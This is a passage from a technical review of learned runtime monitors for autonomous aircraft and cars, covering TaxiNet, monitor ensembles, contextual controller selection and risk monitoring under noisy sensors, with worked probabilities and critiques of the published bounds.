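Retraining left some failures, particularly at runway intersections. So for the tutorial, Torfah and colleagues learned monitors for a TaxiNet network that still had trouble with shadows. The specification now required the plane to get within 2.5 metres of the centreline in 10 seconds and stay there. They ran 500 simulations and set the prediction horizon to 5 steps. A window counted as safe if the specification held in at least eight of the ten steps after the horizon. This is more lenient than the formal definition, under which a single violation makes a window unsafe.

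Even a coarse description of the conditions gives far more cases than 500 runs can cover. With 16 times of day, 6 types of cloud, 4 levels of rain, 8 starting positions, and skid marks either present or absent, there are 6,144 combinations at each step. Even if only the skid marks can change during a window of ten steps, there are over three million possible windows, so a tree has to generalise from the few that appear in the runs.

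The first monitor's only inputs were the weather, the time of day, and the plane's starting position and heading. It raised most of its alarms between noon and 6 pm in clear weather, and far fewer on very cloudy afternoons, when the plane casts no shadow. The algorithm had thus found the same weakness the engineers had found in 2020, although shadows were not one of its inputs.

But even with this monitor on, the plane left the runway in many simulations near the markers 1,000 feet along, where a long stretch of black skid marks covered the centreline. After noticing this, Torfah and colleagues added skid marks to the monitor's signals and lengthened its window from one step to ten. The second monitor raised an alarm after ten steps on the marks. A stand-in for a human pilot then brought the plane back to the centre, and TaxiNet took over again once the plane had passed the marks.

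The tutorial illustrates both monitors with example runs but doesn't report how often they missed a danger or raised a false alarm, so it shows that the method can work but not how well. The method also depends heavily on the choice of signals. The algorithm couldn't have discovered the skid marks by itself because it had no signal for them, so someone had to watch the failures and guess the cause. This is the problem of unknown variables again, and simulation helps with it only if the simulator happens to include the variable nobody thought of. A real plane would also need a way to detect skid marks without relying on the camera network, perhaps from its position and a map of the runway.

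### A parked car in three scenarios

Cluitmans's thesis gives the error rates that the tutorial leaves out, but for a simpler system. A car drives along a road and must avoid the one car parked on it. The monitor uses signals from the past half second to predict one second ahead (l = 5 and d = 10), and the car brakes if the monitor raises an alarm. The signals are the distances from the car's two front corners to the parked car, how fast those distances change, and the steering angle. Cluitmans ran the loop for 50 rounds, with 2,000 new simulations in each.

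In the first scenario, the cars crash whenever they are in the same lane and never otherwise, and the monitor has an extra signal for whether they are. The second scenario drops both the rule and the signal. In the third, the car starts at the roadside behind the parked car and has to pull out around it.

| Scenario | Crashes without monitor | Crashes with final monitor | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
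| 1. Same lane or not | 27.40% | 0% | 27.40% |
| 2. Ordinary lane driving | 38.40% | 2.50% | 40.15% |
| 3. Pulling out | 35.48% | 5.40% | 74.13% |

The first result is perfect, as expected, because a tree with one question solves the problem. The second is good, with few unnecessary alarms. In the third scenario, the monitor still prevents most crashes, but it raises an alarm in about twice as many runs as would have crashed, so at least half of the alarms were probably unnecessary. In some later rounds, its alarm rate came close to 100 percent. The monitors from the first few rounds were arguably better, so adding counterexamples doesn't guarantee improvement.

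These final figures may also overstate the monitors' performance, because Cluitmans measured them on the runs used to train the first monitor. In the two harder scenarios, the only remaining crashes were those with less than a full second's warning, or none, so the braking worked whenever it had enough time.

Cluitmans blames overfitting, meaning that the tree learned chance patterns in the training data, and suggests this happened because each question in the tree concerns a single signal, while the danger depends on combinations of signals. For example, whether a car 5 metres away is a threat depends on how fast it is getting closer. A tree can express "less than one second from impact" only as a long series of separate limits on distance and speed, and in the third scenario the tree grew from 213 to 415 nodes. Cluitmans proposes trying random forests or neural networks instead, though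 those would be harder for an engineer to read.

The driver in these experiments was a short program that keeps the car in its lane, so the experiments didn't test the method on the kind of component it was designed for. The trees already didn't predict this program well, and a neural network that fails for obscure reasons would probably be harder to predict.

### Domains from recorded data

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) derive operating conditions without simulating failures at all. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, start from recorded conditions, such as combinations of altitude and speed. Around each recorded point xᵢ they place a bell-shaped function αᵢ that equals 1 at the point and falls towards 0 further away. They combine these into a single score

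α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) (1 − α₂(x)) … (1 − α_N(x))

and count a condition x as inside the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. If engineers know that certain conditions lie outside, the method shrinks the nearby bells until the scores there are low enough.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on two parts of an aircraft collision-avoidance system for which they knew the true ODD. Over 99 percent of the conditions the method accepted were inside the true ODD. But the method also rejected many conditions that were inside it, because large areas of the ODD did not appear in the records. At a threshold meant to exclude only 10 percent of conditions like the recorded ones, it accepted 59 percent of the test points inside the true ODD for the vertical part and 46 percent for the horizontal part.

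The method is deterministic and gives the same ODD whatever the order of the data, which helps with certification. It also needs no simulator. But Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that it finds where data are dense, which may not be where the system is safe. Dario and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in ODD monitoring generally, where the limits that matter to the whole system don't always match the limits on the data a learned component receives. If TaxiNet's records contained many clear afternoons, the DLR method would include clear afternoons in the domain unless someone had already marked them as dangerous.

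## How do later monitors handle errors, several controllers and noisy sensors?

A monitor learned from an unlucky sample of simulated runs can be inaccurate. Standard learning theory guarantees only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned monitor's error rate is within ε of the best that any monitor of its type could achieve. This leaves a probability of up to δ that the error rate is higher. More training data lowers that probability, but a monitor with many input signals may need more data than the learning algorithm can handle. In *Learning Monitor Ensembles for Operational Design Domains*, Torfah, Joshi and colleagues (2023) therefore train many monitors on small samples and combine them.

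### Majority votes

Suppose five monitors are each wrong 10 percent of the time, and the car follows the majority. The vote is wrong only if at least three monitors are wrong at once. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.0086

or about 0.9 percent. Now suppose that none of the five has a signal for skid marks, and that skid marks mislead all of them in 8 percent of situations. Each monitor can still have an overall error rate of 10 percent, but the vote is now wrong about 8 percent of the time. Another 95 monitors with the same blind spot would not improve it.

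Torfah, Joshi and colleagues train each monitor on its own runs, so one bad monitor doesn't make another more likely. But all the monitors use the same signals, and all the runs come from the same Scenic program, so the monitors can easily make the same mistakes. The paper's theorem holds even if they do. Whenever the vote is wrong, at least half of the monitors are wrong, so the vote's error rate is at most twice the monitors' average error rate.

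The paper's main claim is that the risk of error falls exponentially with the number of monitors. For n monitors, its bound on the vote's expected error rate is

2 × [L + ε + δ + γ + e^(−γ²n) × ((1 − γ)(L + ε) + 1)]

where L is the error rate of the best possible monitor of this type, and γ is a margin chosen to make the bound as low as possible. The exponential term reflects the chance that duds make up a much larger share of the ensemble than δ, and this chance does fall quickly. The other terms don't, so the bound never drops below 2(L + ε + δ).

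The bound also approaches that floor slowly, because a small γ requires a large n. If L, ε and δ are all 1 percent, the floor is 6 percent, and the bound is about 50 percent for 100 monitors and 22 percent for 1,000. A single monitor trained to the same standard has an expected error rate of at most L + ε + δ, or 3 percent. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a vote is more accurate than one monitor. The better theoretical argument for voting is that it protects against getting a bad monitor by chance, since an ensemble is extremely unlikely to consist mostly of bad monitors.

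Torfah, Joshi and colleagues describe their analysis as conservative, and their experiment gave more encouraging results. In it, a simulated car keeps to its lane using a neural network that estimates the car's distance from the lane's centre using camera images. The researchers trained 100 decision trees, each on 50 simulations, to predict 10 steps ahead from the last 15 steps. The input signals included rain, cloud, the sun's angle, radar readings and approaching turns. On 500 test runs, the trees' majority vote had fewer missed alarms and fewer false alarms than the average tree, and both rates fell as the number of trees grew from 10 to 100.

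They also tried picking the best single tree with Thompson sampling, a method that tests every candidate but gives more tests to those that have done well so far. With 40 trees, it needed 2,221 tests under a loose stopping rule and 10,087 under a strict one. The chosen tree usually beat the average, and the car then has to run only one monitor. A larger pool didn't help much, because one of the first 20 trees was already among the best. (The printed error bound for this method has a sign error that lets it fall below zero. With the sign corrected, its floor is L + ε + δ.)

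### Choosing between controllers

The monitors described so far respond to danger only by handing over to the fail-safe controller. That may be unnecessary if the car has another controller that copes well with the present conditions. *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, including Seshia and Torfah, 2026) describes a car with several neural-network controllers and a monitor that picks the safest one for the current *context*. The context consists of the weather, the time of day, whether the car is at an intersection, and the distance to other road users. If even the best controller seems too risky, the monitor switches to the fail-safe.

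They treat learning such a monitor as a *contextual bandit* problem, named after slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown odds and has to decide which to try next. In the contextual version, the odds depend on the circumstances. Here the machines are the controllers, and a win is a run without a violation. Violations in simulation do no harm, so the algorithm can choose its trials purely for what it can learn from them.

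The method assumes that the probability of a violation follows a logistic formula,

P(violation) = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ·ξ))

where ξ is a list of numbers describing the context and θ is a list of weights, one list for each controller. Under this formula, each feature of the context multiplies the odds of a violation by a fixed factor. Suppose a controller fails in 10 percent of runs on a dry, straight road, which is odds of 1 to 9. If rain multiplies the odds by 4 and an intersection multiplies them by 3, the failure rate is 31 percent in rain, 25 percent at intersections, and 57 percent at intersections in rain. The formula cannot describe a controller that handles rain and intersections well separately but fails when they coincide, unless the designer adds that combination as a feature. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues note that a neural network could supply such features.

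In each round, the algorithm picks the controller and context about which it is most uncertain, runs them in the simulator and records whether a violation occurred. It then adjusts the weights to make all the outcomes so far as probable as possible. It measures the uncertainty as

√(ξᵀ H⁻¹ ξ)

where H is a matrix that sums up the controller's earlier runs. The value is high if few of those runs took place in a similar context. A run counts for more in H if its outcome was hard to predict, with a violation probability near one half.

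### What the regret bound covers

*Regret* is the amount by which the monitor falls short of the best possible choice. For a given context, it is the probability of a violation with the controller the monitor picks, minus the probability with the best controller. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues take the largest such difference over all contexts and prove that after T rounds it is at most of the order of

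log(T) / √T

so that four times as many rounds roughly halve it. A monitor with no regret can still have many violations. If every controller leaves the lane in at least 40 percent of foggy runs, a monitor that picks the 40 percent controller has zero regret in fog.

The proof also assumes the logistic formula is true, and the bound leaves out constants that matter in practice. These grow with the number of controllers and features, and are especially large if some controller almost never fails, because little can be learned from a run with a predictable outcome. For 15 controllers, four features and 1,000 rounds, roughly the scale of the experiments, the full bound is above 1 unless the proof's unspecified constants are small. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so the theorem may give no information at that scale.

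### Fifteen controllers in two scenarios

In the first scenario, the car only had to keep to its lane behind another car. In the second, it also had to avoid cars and pedestrians in a town. Sorting distances into five ranges gave 140 possible contexts in the first scenario and 700 in the second.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues began with 15 specialist controllers, each trained in a single context, such as a clear noon with no car ahead, and tested them only in those 15 contexts. Averaging the controllers' outputs, a common way to combine them, broke the safety specification in over half of the lane-keeping runs and almost 90 percent of the town runs. Choosing a controller by context raised the share of safe runs by around 30 percent, even without the fail-safe. With the fail-safe, the share reached at most about 80 percent for lane keeping and 70 percent in town, with false-alarm rates of up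 to 30 percent needed to get there.

The same specialists did worse across all 140 or 700 contexts. Without the fail-safe, every method failed in more than half of those runs. A neural network that blends the controllers' outputs according to the context did slightly better than the monitor at lane keeping and equally well in town. Once the monitor could use the fail-safe, it did better than the network, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

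When all 15 controllers had trained on every context, plain averaging did slightly better than the monitor at lane keeping with the fail-safe off. The controllers were all about equally good, so choosing between them gained little. At false-alarm rates of 10 percent or more, the monitor did slightly better. It also beat averaging in town, after the controllers had trained on more images. Having 15 controllers instead of one made only about 3 percent more lane-keeping runs safe, but it cut false alarms significantly because the monitor was more often confident in at least one controller.

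The comparison with averaging is useful, but none of these systems is close to safe. The fail-safe also used CARLA's built-in lane following, which has access to the simulator's own map and positions. The monitor considers only the present context, and predicting what will happen next is left to future work. In training, a single controller drives for the whole run, but in use the monitor may switch controllers at an intersection and switch back afterwards. The regret bound doesn't cover dangers caused by the switching itself.

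### How risky is it to land?

A contextual monitor treats its observations as correct, but sensor readings can be wrong. Junges, Torfah and Seshia (2021), in *Runtime Monitors for Markov Decision Processes*, calculate the risk that remains after a series of unreliable readings. Their example is a plane coming in to land while a maintenance vehicle may be crossing the runway.

Suppose the runway is occupied with probability 0.1. The plane's sensor reports "clear" 90 percent of the time when the runway is clear, and 20 percent of the time when it is occupied. After one "clear" reading, Bayes' rule puts the probability that the runway is occupied at

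(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 percent. The plane takes another reading further down, but by then the vehicle may have moved. If a clear runway has a 5 percent chance of becoming occupied in the meantime, and a vehicle already on it stays there, the risk rises to 7.3 percent before the second reading. Another "clear" then brings it down to 1.7 percent. This alternation of prediction and correction is known as *filtering*. The figures assume that the sensor's errors are independent. If fog hides the vehicle both times, the second reading is worth very little.

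Filtering is fast when every step has a known probability, but the probability that the vehicle's driver ignores a signal to wait may be unknown. Junges and colleagues therefore use a *Markov decision process*, a model in which some steps are random and others are choices with no assigned probability. In their runway model, the vehicle has three possible positions and the plane three possible distances. The sensor becomes more accurate as the plane gets closer. According to Torfah's slides *Runtime Monitoring under Uncertainty in Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), when the vehicle is to the right of the runway, the sensor reports its position correctly half of the time from far away, two thirds of the time at medium distance and 19 times out of 20 from close up.

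The monitor assumes the worst about the free choices. For a sequence of readings τ, it computes

R(τ) = max over σ of Σ P_σ(π | τ) × r(π)

where σ is a way of making all the choices, π is a possible course of events, and r(π) is the danger at its end, such as the probability of a crash within the next 20 steps. The monitor raises an alarm if R(τ) exceeds a threshold.

Filtering scales badly here. If the driver has two options at each step, there are over a million sequences of choices after 20 steps, and each may lead to a different set of probabilities for where the vehicle is. The monitor can discard any set that is a mixture of others, because a mixture is never riskier than the riskiest set in it. This helps a lot in practice, but the number of sets can still grow exponentially in the worst case. Junges and colleagues found an alternative that takes only polynomial time. It makes a copy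 of the model for each time step and uses model checking, an automated way of analysing all of a model's behaviours, to find the highest risk consistent with the readings.

Both methods need a complete model with correct probabilities. In 2024, Junges, Seshia and Torfah used active learning, in which the algorithm chooses the examples it learns from. Torfah describes the aim as learning a monitor that raises an alarm for exactly those observations whose risk exceeds the threshold. The input still includes the probabilities of the system's runs and of the sensor's readings.

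### Intervals in place of exact probabilities

If the probability that the runway is occupied could be anywhere between 0.05 and 0.2, a cautious monitor uses 0.2. After one "clear" reading, the risk is then 5.3 percent instead of 2.4. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Torfah but not Seshia, applies this idea to *hidden Markov models*. These describe a system that moves between states at random while the monitor receives only noisy signs of the current state. The paper replaces each transition probability with an interval. The monitor then reports the highest risk that any model within the intervals allows, which it can still compute in polynomial time.

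The intervals come from simulated runs. Suppose the interval for one transition is 0.1 to 0.9 and counts for as much as 10 observations. The simulator then visits the starting state 100 times and makes this transition 20 times. The new limits are

(10 × 0.1 + 20) / 110 ≈ 0.19 and (10 × 0.9 + 20) / 110 ≈ 0.26.

If new data contradict an interval, the method gives the old limits less weight. It then tests the monitor on sample readings and compares the highest and lowest risk the intervals allow. Where the two are far apart, it runs more simulations of similar situations.

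Skurka and colleagues prove that if the true model lies inside the intervals, the monitor never underestimates the risk compared with an ideal monitor that knows the true probabilities. They also prove that the intervals converge to the true probabilities as the number of runs goes to infinity. Neither result guarantees that the intervals contain the true probabilities after a finite number of runs. If the true probability in the example above is 0.27, a sample with 20 or fewer transitions occurs about 7 percent of the time, and the resulting interval excludes the true value. A model with thousands of transitions will probably have some intervals with this error.

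If the true system lies outside the intervals, the monitor is no longer guaranteed to be cautious. Suppose the runway is really occupied 40 percent of the time, on a busy day missing from the simulations. The true risk after a "clear" reading is 12.9 percent, but the monitor reports at most 5.3 percent. If the alarm threshold is 10 percent, the plane lands without a warning. The monitor's check for wide gaps wouldn't reveal the problem, because a narrow interval can still exclude the true value.

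The benchmarks were a board game, a robot that tracks another robot, and several versions of the runway problem:

| Benchmark | States | Transitions | Steps observed | Steps predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snakes and ladders | 101 | 502 | 15 | 5 |
| Robots, smaller | 1,001 | 3,878 | 10 | 20 |
| Robots, larger | 2,161 | 8,667 | 12 | 20 |
| Runway A, smaller | 1,170 | 5,557 | 15 | 25 |
| Runway A, larger | 10,760 | 56,577 | 125 | 35 |
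| Runway B | 21,520 | 152,170 | 125 | 35 |

On the four smaller models, the interval monitor missed fewer dangers than the ideal monitor at every alarm threshold, with a modest number of false alarms. In the smaller robot benchmark, a monitor that used single learned probabilities instead of intervals underestimated the risk for almost half of the test sequences, while the interval monitor almost never did. Most of these underestimates were slight, but they were sometimes large in a benchmark designed to contain dangerous states that the simulator rarely reaches. The single probabilities in that benchmark were estimated from very few samples. The interval monitor stayed cautious there because its intervals stayed wide. Two monitors learned directly from data, without a model of the system, were much less accurate.

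The interval monitor is more cautious but slower than the one that uses single probabilities. On the larger robot benchmark, it took about 110 seconds to learn and 20 milliseconds to give each risk estimate, compared with 9 seconds and 1.8 milliseconds.

The method also requires the engineer to list the system's states and the possible transitions between them. Skurka and colleagues tested an incomplete list by withholding some variables from the learner. The convergence proof then doesn't apply, and in snakes and ladders the interval monitor underestimated the risk for some sequences. Larger models also caused problems. On the larger version of runway A, every method's estimates were far from the ideal monitor's, possibly because dangerous runs were rare. The full runway B benchmark did not finish within 12 hours.
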